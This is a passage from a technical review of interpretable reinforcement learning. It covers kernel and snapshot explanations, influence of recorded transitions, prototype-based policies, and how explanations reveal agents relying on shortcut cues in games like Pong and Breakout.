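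The researchers then strengthened these features in the original model, without any reinforcement learning. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less. The early training had therefore mainly taught the model to put answers it could already find into the required format. Another 2,000 steps of training did improve accuracy regardless of format, from 30.0% to 40.8%.

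Du and colleagues also found a group of features related to arithmetic. Removing them made the trained model much worse at maths, but adding them to the original model produced only a small part of the trained model's improvement. This suggests that a feature can be necessary for a behaviour without being enough to produce it.

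## Sparse kernel models that explain values by remembered situations

Saliency maps and sparse autoencoders describe the current input and the network's response to it. A sparse kernel model instead compares the current situation with a small number of remembered ones, called snapshots. Each snapshot is a state together with an action, and the model estimates a Q-value as

Q(s, a) ≈ Σ w_i · k((s, a), (s_i, a_i))

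where the kernel k scores how similar the current state and action are to snapshot i, and w_i is that snapshot's weight.

Take the version of the paddle game in which the ball keeps bouncing and the agent earns 1 for every step until it misses. The agent is considering a move to the right. This has a similarity of 0.9 to a snapshot with a weight of +50, and 0.2 to one with a weight of −10. The estimated Q-value is

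0.9 × 50 + 0.2 × (−10) = 43

Nearly all of this comes from the first snapshot, so a reader could say the move has a high value because it resembles that earlier moment.

A common kernel is exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²), which is 1 for identical situations and falls towards 0 as they get further apart, at a rate set by the constant γ. Many of these models multiply a kernel for states by one for actions. If we code left, stay and right as −1, 0 and 1, and set γ to 1, moving right has an action similarity of 0.37 to staying and 0.02 to moving left. A snapshot of a move to the right therefore also affects the estimate for the stay action in the same state.

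### How the model decides what to keep

A model that kept every situation the agent had met would be unreadable. Sparse Bayesian learning, the method behind the relevance vector machine, keeps only a few. It gives each situation's weight a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1/α_i. A small α_i lets the weight move far from 0, a large one holds it near 0, and an infinite one fixes it at 0, which removes the situation from the model.

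The algorithm chooses the α values that make the recorded Q-values most probable, averaged over all the weights the prior allows. *Analysis of Sparse Bayesian Learning* (Faul and Tipping, 2001) proved that if the other α values stay fixed, each α_i has a single best value, sometimes infinite, which a formula gives directly. *Fast Marginal Likelihood Maximisation for Sparse Bayesian Models* (Tipping and Faul, 2003) used this result to speed up training by adding or deleting one candidate at a time.

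The choice depends on two numbers:

s_i = φ_iᵀ C⁻¹ φ_i and q_i = φ_iᵀ C⁻¹ t

Here φ_i lists the similarity of every recorded situation to candidate i, and t lists the recorded Q-values. The matrix C describes the variation that noise and the other snapshots already account for. The quality factor q_i measures how well the candidate fits what the others leave unexplained. The sparsity factor s_i reflects how much the candidate overlaps with the others, and it sets the bar that q_i² has to clear:

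- If q_i² > s_i and the candidate isn't in the model, add it with α_i = s_i² / (q_i² − s_i).
- If q_i² > s_i and it is already in the model, keep it and recalculate α_i.
- If q_i² ≤ s_i and it is in the model, delete it.

Suppose the agent has recorded two moments, A and B, with a similarity of 0.9 and Q-values of 50 and 46, and the noise variance is 4. For A, q² is 522, which is greater than s at 0.45, so the algorithm adds A with a weight of about 50. The model now predicts about 45 for B, close to the recorded 46. For B, q² is now 0.002, which is less than s at 0.005, so the algorithm leaves B out.

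If B's Q-value is 40 instead, A alone fits less well. B's q² is 0.012, and the algorithm adds B. Once the α values settle, A has a weight of about +62 and B of about −14. B is still a good situation, with a Q-value of 40. Its weight is negative only because A's weight, on its own, would make the estimate for B too high. We therefore can't tell from the sign of a weight whether a situation was good or bad.

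### From learning aid to explanation

Researchers brought the method into reinforcement learning mainly to make learning more stable. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Relevance Vector Machines* (2016), Lee and Anderson used it instead of a neural network to choose actions. Their agent collects 1,000 steps, fits a model to them, and carries the snapshots over to the next batch if the fit is good enough. This stops the agent from forgetting situations it hasn't met recently. In *Sparse Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Lee also describes a version that updates the model after every step without carrying snapshots over. On a simple test task, it learned well with up to 40 states but became unreliable with 100.

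In the mountain car task, the model kept an average of 11.5 snapshots over ten runs. A support vector machine, an older kernel method, kept 286. One trained model had 12 snapshots: three for accelerating backwards, five for not accelerating and four for accelerating forwards. Two of the snapshots for accelerating backwards showed the car near the bottom of the valley and already rolling backwards, where pushing further back helps it build up speed. Kernel explanations are easiest to read in a task like this, where each state is just a position and a velocity and all 12 snapshots fit on one graph.

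A harder task involved a simulated octopus arm, with 82 numbers in the state and 33 in each action. In *Relevance Vector Sampling for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Space*, Lee and Anderson describe a trained model with 21 snapshots but only two different actions, which the arm alternated to curl towards its goal. They suggest that snapshots tend to settle on the peaks of the Q-values, which would make them examples of the agent's best moves. But the model can also keep a situation to correct its estimate for a neighbouring one, as it did with B.

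Lee called the stored situations "snapshot memory" and suggested that people could review them to analyse the "critical causes" of a solution. Most later work on snapshots as explanations starts from this idea.

The model is least useful for predicting what an agent will do in unfamiliar situations. If a ball is much faster than any in the snapshots, every similarity is close to 0, and so is the estimated Q-value. The model's uncertainty estimate should also rise there, but Lee and Anderson acknowledge that with relevance vector machines it can fall far from the training data.

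### Monitoring a neural agent

In 2018, Dao, Mishra and Lee, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Monitor for Snapshot Recording*, turned the method into a post-hoc explanation. Their DRL-Monitor runs alongside a neural agent, which still chooses all the actions. They tested it with Double DQN, an improved version of DQN. It works as follows:

1. The network learns to play from images.
2. For each recent situation, the monitor records the output of the last layer before the one that calculates Q-values. It also turns the action into a short vector, such as (−1, 0) for left and (0, 1) for up.
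3. The monitor fits a sparse Bayesian model to the network's Q-values, using the new situations and the snapshots it already has.
4. If the fit is good enough, the monitor saves the new snapshots as images, with their actions and weights. If a new snapshot has a similarity of more than 0.99 to a saved one, the monitor only updates the saved one's weight.

For the Atari games, a fit was good enough if its error was below 10% of the error from always predicting the average Q-value. The model then accounts for at least 99% of the variance in the Q-values it was fitted to. In the maze described below, the limit was 50%, which corresponds to at least 75% of the variance.

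Even the stricter limit doesn't guarantee that the model ranks actions in the same order as the network, because Q-values often differ much more between situations than between actions. If Q-values in the paddle game typically differ from their average by 15, the limit allows a typical error of 1.5, which is enough to reverse the order of two actions worth 50 and 49.

The first test was an 8 × 8 maze. The agent lost 1 point per move and 5 for hitting a wall, and gained 30 at the goal. Some snapshots had negative weights early in training, but by the end all the active ones (those with weights not close to 0) had positive weights. Dao and colleagues attribute this to the agent's recent experience, which by then was mostly good moves. Weights were also low on the right side of the maze, where the agent had rarely been. A weight therefore depends on what the agent has experienced as well as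 on how good a move is.

The researchers also started the trained agent from an unfamiliar square, and it took a roundabout route. For each decision, they displayed the three most similar snapshots. They say these show when and how the agent went wrong.

In Pong, the monitor had saved 764 snapshots by the end of training, of which 221 were active. The researchers examined the three with the largest absolute weights at several stages. After 300,000 training steps, these showed moments just before the agent lost a point. After 1.5 million, they showed the agent catching the ball at close range, and after 1.9 million, some showed it moving while the ball was still far away. When the trained agent played its usual winning shot, the three most similar snapshots all showed nearly the same shot.

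In *Ms. Pac-Man*, there were 993 snapshots, 236 of them active. At an early stage, the top three had negative weights and showed the agent standing still. Later ones showed it moving towards food. At 2.4 million steps, one with a negative weight showed the agent moving towards a ghost, but two with positive weights showed it moving towards food with a ghost nearby. The researchers concluded that the agent valued food too highly compared with its safety, and called this the key reason Double DQN can't match human players at the game. *Evidence-based Debugging with DRL-Monitor* (Dao and Lee, 2019) uses the same case as an example of finding a fault in an agent.

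This conclusion may be right, but it rests on the researchers' own reading of two or three images. A positive weight could be a correction for another snapshot, like B's negative weight. The move in the image could be a random one that the agent made to explore during training. The ghost might have been too far away to catch the agent. To test the claim, researchers could place a ghost between the agent and some food, as Atrey and colleagues moved enemies in *Amidar*, and count how often the agent still went for the food.

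### Fewer snapshots, larger errors

A set of 993 images is too large to look through easily. *Snapshot-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dao, 2022) describes a 2021 version that saves fewer images, for agents trained with PPO. It makes two main changes. First, it models the value of each state instead of the Q-value of each action, so it doesn't need separate snapshots for different actions in similar states. Second, it applies a saliency mask to each image, keeping only the areas that most affect the chosen action. Situations that differ only in the hidden areas then look the same to the model, so one snapshot can represent them all.

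A threshold sets how much of the image the mask hides. The table shows the number of snapshots at each threshold and, for *Breakout*, the model's typical error in estimating the network's state values.

| Threshold | Snapshots, Pong | Snapshots, *Breakout* | Error, *Breakout* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no mask) | 357 | 414 | 0.0 |
| 0.2 | 65 | 152 | 1.30 |
| 0.4 | 82 | 128 | 1.39 |
| 0.6 | 86 | 150 | 1.56 |
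| 0.8 | 78 | 124 | 1.82 |

Almost all of the reduction comes from the mildest mask. Hiding more of the image increases the error in *Breakout* but barely reduces the number of snapshots, and in *Pong* the number rises. The algorithm was set to stop once the error fell below 0.1 or after 2,000 steps. With a mask, the errors in *Breakout* were 13 to 18 times that target, so those models presumably reached the step limit.

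Dao attributes the error to the similarity of the masked images. Suppose two situations in the paddle game look the same except for the number of balls remaining, and their values are 50 and 10. If the mask hides the ball counter, the model has to give both situations the same value. If it estimates 30, it is wrong by 20 each time.

The design makes this kind of error likely, because the mask keeps the parts of the screen that matter for the action, while the model estimates the value of the state. Greydanus and colleagues' two maps of *Breakout* showed that action and value can depend on different parts of the screen, so the mask could hide the tunnel that the value estimate depends on.

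Modelling state values also makes the snapshots less useful for explaining actions. They can help show why the network gives a situation a high value, but not why it moved the paddle right instead of left.

Dao compares the new Pong results with the 764 snapshots from 2018. But only 221 of those were active, fewer than the 357 that the new method kept without a mask. The two versions also used different agents and kernels, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change helped.

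Individual snapshots give some support to the idea that the mask removes duplicates. When the threshold rose from 0.6 to 0.8 in *Breakout*, three of the discarded images showed the agent aiming for the last brick, making a high-scoring shot and catching the ball. Similar images remained in the model. The researcher again supplied the descriptions of what the agent was doing, and described one image of a missed ball as showing "a regret".

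### Do the snapshots help an agent learn?

In *Relevant Experiences in Replay Buffer*, Dao and Lee tested whether the situations the monitor selects are useful for training. Double DQN stores its recent experience and repeatedly learns from random samples of it, a technique called experience replay. Dao and Lee instead drew half of each 64-step sample from steps the monitor had marked as relevant and half from the rest.

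The reported average improvement over ordinary replay was 47% across 11 Atari games. The gains were clearest in games such as Boxing and Tennis. In Pong and Freeway, ordinary replay already reached the maximum score.

Nine of the games had only one training run per method, and results can vary a lot from run to run. *Boxing* and *Enduro* had five runs each, and the improvement was statistically significant in both. The agents also stored only 10,000 steps, compared with 50,000 in the original monitor experiments, and choosing the right steps may matter less when the agent can store more of them.

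The 47% figure is hard to interpret because of how Dao and Lee calculated it:

(new score − human score) / (ordinary replay's score − human score)

If a human scores 100, ordinary replay 102 and the new method 104, the result is 2, or a 100% improvement, although the two methods' scores differ by only 2 points. If ordinary replay instead scores 50 and the new method 75, the result is 0.5, which makes a clear improvement look like a decline.

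Even a reliable improvement wouldn't show that the selected steps were turning points in the agent's training. The monitor avoids keeping situations that are nearly the same, so its selection is probably more varied than a random sample, and variety alone could help the agent learn. A comparison with steps chosen only for variety would test this, but Dao and Lee compared their method only with ordinary replay and a method that more often replays steps where the agent's predictions were most wrong.

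### Does a similar snapshot explain the decision?

The first problem is that the meaning of "similar" isn't always clear. In the mountain car task, two situations are similar if the car has nearly the same position and velocity, which anyone can check. DRL-Monitor instead compares the outputs of the network's last layer, and nobody knows what these numbers represent. Two images that look alike to us may have very different outputs, or the reverse, so we can't tell from a similarity of 0.9 what two situations have in common.

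The similarities could still be useful for testing ideas about the agent. An agent that predicts the landing point might treat two balls as similar if they will land in the same place, even if one is drifting right and the other is falling straight down. An agent that follows the ball might treat balls at the same position as similar, whichever way they are moving. Researchers could build such pairs and compare their similarity scores for clues about the network's features, then change the game to test whether the agent relies on those features.

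The second problem is that a snapshot may not have caused the Q-values it helps to represent, because the monitor fits its model to numbers the network has already calculated. If two snapshots are identical under the kernel, the second adds nothing once the first is in the model. Which one the model keeps can depend on the order in which the algorithm considers them, and fitting starts from a randomly chosen snapshot. To find out which experience an estimate depends on, researchers have to remove some of it.

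### Finding the records an estimate depends on

Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, define importance by removal. A transition is one recorded step: a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Its influence is

v̂ without the transition − v̂

where v̂ is the estimated value of a policy. The researchers estimate this value from data collected under a different policy, as one might do with hospital records before letting a new treatment policy near any patients.

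One of Gottesman and colleagues' methods estimates a Q-value by averaging over all recorded transitions within a certain distance. Suppose there are three such transitions in the paddle game, with estimated returns of 50, 48 and 10. The average is 36. Without the third transition it would be 49, so removing that transition changes the estimate by 13, or 36%. Removing it also changes the estimates for earlier states that lead to this one. Gottesman and colleagues derived formulas that calculate the full effect of removing each transition without refitting the model every time.

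Influence and weight can be very different. If the agent has 500 nearly identical records of the same catch, a sparse model may keep one of them and give it a large weight. Removing that record from the data would change almost nothing, because 499 others could take its place. The most influential transitions tend to have few neighbours and to belong to sequences that the policy would follow and that lead to unusually high or low returns.

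The researchers applied the method to records of intensive care patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The policy they evaluated recommended the most common treatment for similar patients. Six of the 6,863 transitions each changed the estimate by more than 5%, and the researchers asked an intensive care doctor to review those six.

One transition changed the value estimate by 29%. It showed a sharp, untreated drop in blood pressure, although the patient was alert and the readings before and after were normal. The doctor thought the low reading was either a measurement error or a brief drop that didn't matter. Another transition appeared to have the wrong time recorded for a treatment. After the researchers corrected these records, neither transition was influential.

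This is some of the strongest evidence in this field that past experience can help people find a real problem, and it comes from medical data rather than a game. But the problems were in the data used to evaluate a policy, and the study didn't explain why a trained agent chose an action. The exact formulas also cover only certain kinds of estimate, which don't include those made with deep neural networks.

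A record's influence on the estimate depends on the estimation method as well as the data. When Gottesman and colleagues applied three other methods to the same simulated cancer treatments, each had a different set of five most influential patient histories. Removing one record at a time can also miss repeated errors. If ten similar patients had the same faulty reading, removing any one of them might barely change the estimate.

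### Finding the moments that decide a game

EDGE, which Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *EDGE*, introduced in 2021, also uses kernels but asks which moments in a game affect its final result. It needs only a record of the states, actions and rewards, so it can be used on an agent whose network is inaccessible. It works as follows:

1. A neural network turns each time step, and each game as a whole, into a list of numbers.
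2. A Gaussian process, a kernel model that also estimates its own uncertainty, combines two kinds of similarity: between time steps and between whole games.
3. A linear model predicts the final reward from the Gaussian process's output for each time step. The size of a time step's coefficient shows its importance.

This study tested its explanations by changing what the agent did, which the studies of DRL-Monitor did not do. The researchers replayed a game up to the sequence of steps that the explanation identified as most important, replaced the agent's actions there with random ones, and then let the agent finish the game. If the explanation is right, changing this short sequence should greatly affect the result. EDGE did best on this test in Pong and in two games between simulated robots.

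In a second test, the agent acted randomly at the 30 steps that were most often important. The table shows the average change in its win rate over three runs, in percentage points. The last column gives the result for the most effective of four other methods for finding important steps.

| Game | EDGE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | −65.5 | −30.3 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −35.1 | −33.9 |
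| Kick-And-Defend | −43.5 | −41.2 |

The advantage is large in Pong. In the two robot games, it is smaller than the variation between runs.

The researchers also used the important steps to defend an agent against a trick. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a runner has to get past a blocker, and another team had trained a blocker to win by falling over in a way that confuses the runner. In games the runner lost, EDGE rated the steps where the blocker did this as highly important. When the researchers hid the blocker from the runner at those steps, the runner's win rate rose by 35.3 percentage points, compared with 25.4 for the best other method. Using EDGE to correct the agents' mistakes was less successful, with gains of 1.2 to 2.9 points.

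These results are good evidence that the selected moments matter, but they don't show what the agent was responding to. In the standard version of EDGE, the coefficients are the same for every game, so step 40 has the same importance whatever happens at that step. This works best when games follow a similar schedule. In the paddle game, the decisive step would come earlier or later depending on how high the ball starts. Guo and colleagues suggest using the kernel to find steps in a particular game that are closely related to the important ones, or letting a small neural network set different coefficients for each game. The second option makes the explanation more specific but adds another network that people can't read.

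## Kernel and prototype models that choose the actions

DRL-Monitor's snapshots describe a neural network that still chooses the actions. Other researchers build policies that choose actions by comparing the current situation with stored examples. Such a policy moves the paddle right when its situation resembles a stored one marked "move right".

### A few remembered states, each with an action

Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020), in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, trained a policy like this on simulated robots. It keeps a small number of states from the agent's experience, each with one action, and blends the actions by similarity:

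a = Σ w_i a_i / (1 + Σ w_i), where w_i = c_i · exp(−τ‖s − s_i‖²)

Here s_i is a stored state, a_i is its action, c_i is its weight, and τ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The 1 in the denominator represents a default action of doing nothing.

Suppose the paddle can move any distance up to 2 units. Two stored states each have a weight of 5, one with the action +2 (right) and the other with −2 (left). The default action, staying still, has a weight of 1. If the current state has similarities of 0.8 and 0.1 to the stored states, the paddle moves (4 × 2 − 0.5 × 2) / 5.5 = 1.27 units right. If the similarities are 0.02 and 0.01, it moves 0.09 units right, and the default action makes up 87% of the blend. A reader can tell from this large share that the situation is unfamiliar, although staying still may be the wrong response.

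Training works as follows:

1. The agent plays, and a neural network estimates which actions did better than average.
2. In every other round, gradient updates adjust the actions and weights but leave the stored states alone.
3. In the remaining rounds, a random search tries swapping stored states for recently visited ones. It prefers sets in which each visited state is close to only one stored state.
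4. The algorithm then removes stored states that hardly affect the policy.

Akrour and colleagues tried the simpler approach of adjusting the stored states by gradient as well, with an extra constraint to keep the agent exploring. One of the two gradient-based versions outscored their own method on each robot task. But some of the resulting "states" showed a robot's limbs passing through each other, and the researchers couldn't relate them to how the robot moved.

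The researchers tested the method on seven tasks. With the most stored states (20 or 40, depending on the task), it beat PPO on five tasks and TRPO, a related neural algorithm, on two. With the fewest stored states (5 or 10), both neural agents beat it on every task. It did much better than a linear policy on most tasks. The researchers didn't compare it with decision trees.

The small policies were the easiest to read. In one policy for a hopping robot, three of the ten stored states accounted for most of the movement. Their actions made the robot push off, turn its ankle and prepare for landing. The researchers could show what each action did by placing the robot in the corresponding state and repeating the action for five steps. However, they picked out these three states by hand after training. When they allowed only three or four states from the start, the robots never learned to walk.

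### Dividing the states into cells

Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, use sharp boundaries instead of a blend. Each state belongs to the cell with the nearest centre, and each cell has its own linear formula for the action. The method copies a neural teacher:

1. Record the teacher's states and actions over 100 games, and start with a single cell.
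2. Fit each cell's formula to the teacher's actions there.
3. In each cell, take the states that are far enough from the centre, and use the teacher's Q-function to rate the action the formula would choose.
4. Group the lowest-rated states into clusters, and make the clusters' averages the centres of new cells.
5. Repeat from step 2.

One policy for the mountain car has just three cells. In the middle one, the force on the car is

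−1.846 · position + 39.945 · velocity − 1.567

At position −0.5, a stationary car gets a force of −0.64, which sends it up the left-hand hill. When it returns to that point with a velocity of 0.03, the force is +0.55, which speeds it up to the right. In the right-hand cell the force is always 1, so the car accelerates towards the goal.

The three cells divide the track almost entirely by position. This is probably because position can vary by 1.8 and velocity by only 0.14, so velocity has little effect on which centre is nearest. Measuring velocity in different units could produce different cells.

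The table shows average scores and numbers of cells over 20 runs. The last two columns are for a version that places new centres at random.

| Task | Numbers in state | Teacher's score | Score | Cells | Score, random centres | Cells, random centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple navigation | 2 | 15.2 | 13.5 | 4 | 13.4 | 6 |
| Mountain car | 2 | 93.7 | 90.8 | 6 | 91.9 | 14 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 161.8 | 154.8 | 56 | 160.8 | 152 |
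| Two-legged walker | 24 | 313.0 | 226.0 | 117 | 195.1 | 364 |

Using Q-values saves many cells, but the method may still waste some, because a low Q-value can mean that no action would help. If the ball is already out of the paddle's reach, every action has a Q-value of 0, and new cells there can't improve the agent's play. VIPER's weights avoid this problem because they measure how much the choice of action matters.

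Deproost and colleagues didn't test trees either. In lunar landing, their policy with 56 cells kept 96% of its teacher's score, while Ringer and Tokic's trees kept 78% with 32 leaves and 90% with 1,024. The two studies used different teachers, though, and a cell's formula can do more than a leaf's fixed action but is harder to read. In the walker task, each cell has a centre with 24 numbers and a formula with 100, so the whole policy contains about 14,500 numbers. Deproost and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between cells are also hard to describe.

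### Comparing raw pixels

Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, copied a DQN that drives a simulated car into support vector machines. With two possible actions, coded as −1 and +1, such a machine chooses

sign(Σ α_i y_i k(x_i, x) + b)

where x is the current screen, x_i is a stored screen, y_i is the teacher's action there, α_i is a learned weight and b is a constant. The stored screens, called support vectors, vote for their actions, and more similar screens have more influence.

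The best machines matched the DQN's driving on three tracks and chose the same action as it did on every test screen. Decision trees also matched its driving, but needed a depth of 16 on single tracks and 20 on all three together.

The machines weren't readable, however. Among those for all three tracks, even the one that kept the fewest training screens kept 28% of them, or about 1,000 pictures. Others kept 70% or 99%. The perfect agreement is also less impressive because the test screens came from the same laps as the training screens and the car always started from the same place, so a machine could do well by matching each test screen to a nearly identical training screen.

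Distance between pixels can be a poor measure of similarity. Suppose the paddle game's screen has one pixel per unit, and the ball fills one pixel. Moving the ball changes two pixels, whether it moves one unit or right across the field. Moving the paddle 2 units changes four. By this measure, a small shift of the paddle counts as a bigger change than any movement of the ball.

### Prototypes attached to a neural network

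Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, compare the features that a trained agent has already learned instead of pixels. Their system, PW-Net, replaces the last layer of the agent's network:

1. The rest of the network, which stays fixed, turns the screen into a list of numbers.
2. People choose examples, called prototypes, for each action, such as a screen on which the car should steer left.
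3. For each prototype, a small trainable layer transforms the list. PW-Net then calculates the similarity log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where d is the distance to the prototype and ε is a small constant.
4. Each action's output is the sum of its similarities, multiplied by weights that people set by hand.
5. Training adjusts only the small layers, so that the outputs match the original agent's.

If ε is 0.01, the similarity is 4.6 for a perfect match, 0.7 at a distance of 1 and 0.1 at a distance of 3.

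*Understanding Deep RL agent decisions* (Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco, 2023) compared PW-Net with versions that learn their own prototypes. In the driving game, PW-Net scored 218.6 and the original agent 218.4. In Pong, PW-Net scored 10.7 and the original agent 11.9. A simple version with learned prototypes scored only 112.1 in the driving game and 8.9 in Pong. The paper's own version starts with the centres of clusters of states as its prototypes and regularly replaces each prototype with the nearest real example. It scored 219.4 in the driving game and 13.0 in Pong.

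In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) choose the prototypes before training the wrapper. A separate network learns to place states with the same action close together while preserving which states are neighbours. It also learns a central point for each action, and the real state nearest that point becomes the prototype.

| Policy | Lunar lander | Two-legged walker |
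|---|---|---|
| Original neural agent | 214.8 | 312.3 |
| Vamshi and Yang's prototypes | 218.0 | 312.1 |
| PW-Net | 216.4 | 308.3 |
| VIPER's tree | −423.2 | −92.4 |

The tree results look too low to be a fair comparison, since VIPER scored 164 in Hu and colleagues' lunar landing test. Vamshi and Yang left VIPER out of Acrobot, saying it can't handle such tasks, but Marton and colleagues' copied trees did almost as well on Acrobot as a neural network. In any case, a tree replaces the whole network, while the wrapper keeps nearly all of it.

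People can read only the final step of the agent that Kenny and colleagues call "interpretable-by-design". Each prototype also has its own trained layer, which can learn to make any state where the agent steers left resemble the "steer left" prototype, so the explanation "this looks like a left turn" may mean little more than "the agent is steering left".

The prototypes may still help people predict failures. Kenny and colleagues found that PW-Net was better than standard explanations at helping people judge when to trust an agent. Vamshi and Yang showed 50 people 20 driving scenes and asked whether the car would drive safely. Half saw prototypes and half got no explanation. The groups rated ordinary scenes similarly, but those who saw prototypes were better at recognising the unfamiliar scenes in which the car failed. This study doesn't show whether a saliency map or a tree would have worked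 as well.

### In what respect are two cases alike?

A stored example gives a precedent for an action, and a person can judge whether that precedent is good. But the example doesn't show which features make it similar to the current state.

Suppose the paddle policy stores the original situation, with the ball at x = 18 moving right at 1 unit per step, and the action "move right". In one new situation, the ball is at the same place but moving left at the same speed. It will land at 12, so the paddle should stay. In another, the ball starts at x = 21 and moves right as before. It will land at 27, so the paddle should move right. The squared distance to the stored state is 4 in the first case and 9 in the second, so the policy treats the first case as the closer match, even though only the second requires the stored action.

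*ProtoX*, a post-hoc method from 2022, deals with part of this problem by learning two separate kinds of similarity, one based on how screens look and the other on the kind of scenario they belong to. This can explain why an agent takes the same action on screens that look different.

Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, instead give each feature a weight. Their system, RSA2C, calculates similarity as

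exp(−½ Σ φ_j (x_j − x′_j)²)

where x_j and x′_j are the values of feature j in the two states, and φ_j is its weight. RSA2C learns as follows:

1. The agent plays, and a kernel model with its own stored states learns to estimate the value of each state.
2. RSA2C calculates each feature's Shapley value for that estimate and uses it to set φ_j.
3. Another kernel model estimates how much better each action was than average. A policy gradient update then changes the actions attached to the policy's stored states.
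4. The policy stores new states until it reaches a size limit. After that, it checks whether the existing stored states can reproduce a new one's effect. If they can't, the new state replaces an old one.

The table shows average scores over ten runs. SAC, like PPO, trains a neural policy.

| Task | Numbers in state | RSA2C | Without Shapley weights | SAC | PPO | Limit on stored states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
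| Pendulum | 3 | −139.8 | −719.0 | −160.5 | −204.8 | 384 |
| Two-legged walker | 24 | 279.2 | 263.9 | 313.5 | 201.9 | 1,024 |
| Ant (a four-legged robot) | 105 | 962.0 | 953.6 | 3,763.6 | 677.5 | 4,096 |

The weights made a huge difference in Pendulum but a small one in the other tasks. Li and colleagues didn't test trees, but Marton and colleagues' much smaller SYMPOL trees scored −323 in Pendulum. The Ant result is worse than it may look because the task normally gives 1 point per step for staying upright, for up to 1,000 steps, so a robot could score about 962 while hardly moving.

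The weights in RSA2C show which features count towards similarity. In Pendulum, the angle counted for more than the speed by the end of training. But the weights come from an estimate of future reward, not from the choice of action. RSA2C could therefore treat two identical shots in the paddle game as different because the number of balls remaining had changed.

### How many examples a policy needs

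In the worst case, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of features. If each example covers a fifth of every feature's range, covering all possible states takes 25 examples with two features, 3,125 with the paddle game's five, and about 6 × 10¹⁶ with 24.

Extra features also make similar situations look different. If two states match in every relevant feature but differ by 0.5 in each of 100 irrelevant ones, RSA2C's formula with every φ_j set to 1 gives them a similarity of about 0.000004. Li and colleagues say a main limitation of their method is that similarity becomes harder to estimate as the state includes more features.

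Agents usually need far fewer stored states than the worst case because they visit only a small fraction of the possible states. A walking robot, for instance, repeats the same few movements. Akrour and colleagues got an ant robot to walk using ten stored states, each made up of 28 numbers. They report that an earlier kernel method used more than 3,000 stored states for a double pendulum, whose state has only four numbers.

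The number of examples also depends on the researchers' settings. In Deproost and colleagues' work, the number of cells increases from 4 to 117 as the state grows from 2 numbers to 24, but the tasks also get harder, and the researchers chose a different minimum distance between cells for each task. In the navigation task, halving this distance raised the number of cells in one policy from 3 to 9.

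PW-Net can work with one prototype per action even when the input is a screen image, because the neural network has already extracted the useful features. A small number of prototypes therefore doesn't mean that the policy is simple, since most of the complexity may be in the network, which is hard to interpret. When Vamshi and Yang added more prototypes, the walker's score rose and then levelled off, while the Pong score rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to noise in the features extracted from pixels.

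## Finding agents that succeed for the wrong reasons

Suppose the paddle game has a second paddle at the top of the screen, which always stays directly above the ball. One policy moves towards the ball, and another moves towards the top paddle. They choose the same action in every state, so they always get the same score. But if the top paddle gets stuck at x = 5, the second policy moves left in the original situation and loses the ball.

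Shortcut learning means relying on a cue that correlates with the right action only during training. An explanation is useful if it reveals the cue before the cue fails, and more useful if it also suggests a fix. In several of the best-known cases, however, the researchers knew about the fault before they looked at the explanation.

### A clue planted on the screen

Greydanus and colleagues tested their blur maps on a fault they had created. They added a few pixels to the top of each screen in *Pong*, *Breakout* and *Space Invaders* to show which action a strong agent would most probably choose. They then trained agents to imitate the strong agent on these screens. Control agents had the same training, but the extra pixels had random values, so these agents had to use the game itself.

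All the agents scored at least as well as humans, and the researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. But the saliency maps of the two kinds differed clearly in all three games. Both kinds had the extra pixels on their screens, so the difference came from the information those pixels contained.

The researchers also surveyed 31 students, who watched videos of two *Breakout* agents, first without saliency maps and then with them. The table shows which agent the students thought had the more robust strategy.

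| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Agent with the clue | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

With the maps, 67.7% also said that the agent with the clue mainly used the extra pixels, whereas without them the same share had said it mainly used the ball. The maps seem to have helped, although 13 of the 31 students still didn't choose the control agent. No group watched the videos twice without maps, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the games again.

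This was an easy test because the extra pixels have no role in *Breakout*, so any highlighting there looks suspicious, and because the researchers knew where to look. They didn't try to repair the agents, though removing the pixels and training again would have been simple.

The maps also helped the researchers find a problem they hadn't planted. Some partly trained *Ms. Pac-Man* agents seemed to track the corridors they had cleared instead of the ghosts, so the researchers checked the rewards and found that the agent received no penalty when a ghost caught it. This is true whether or not they read the maps correctly. But these agents were playing badly, so it was already clear that something was wrong. DRL-Monitor's snapshots suggested a similar fault in the same game, but its developers didn't test this by changing the game.

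### The Pong agent that watches its opponent

Delfosse and colleagues found a fault that nobody had deliberately introduced when they read a decision tree from one of their concept bottleneck agents, SCoBots, which had learned to play Pong from a list of objects and relations. In the state they examined, the tree selected its action using the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of information about the ball.

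The opponent's paddle is programmed to follow the ball's height with a small delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the researchers found a 99.6% correlation between the two heights. The game also draws the ball with a flicker, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide to the ball's height than the ball itself.

To test this, they changed the game in two ways. In one version the opponent is invisible but still plays, and in the other it stops moving after it returns the ball. With the opponent hidden, both the SCoBots and ordinary neural agents fell to about the level of random play. But hiding the opponent also gives the agent an input it never saw in training, which could itself hurt performance. The stationary opponent is a better test because every object is still on the screen.

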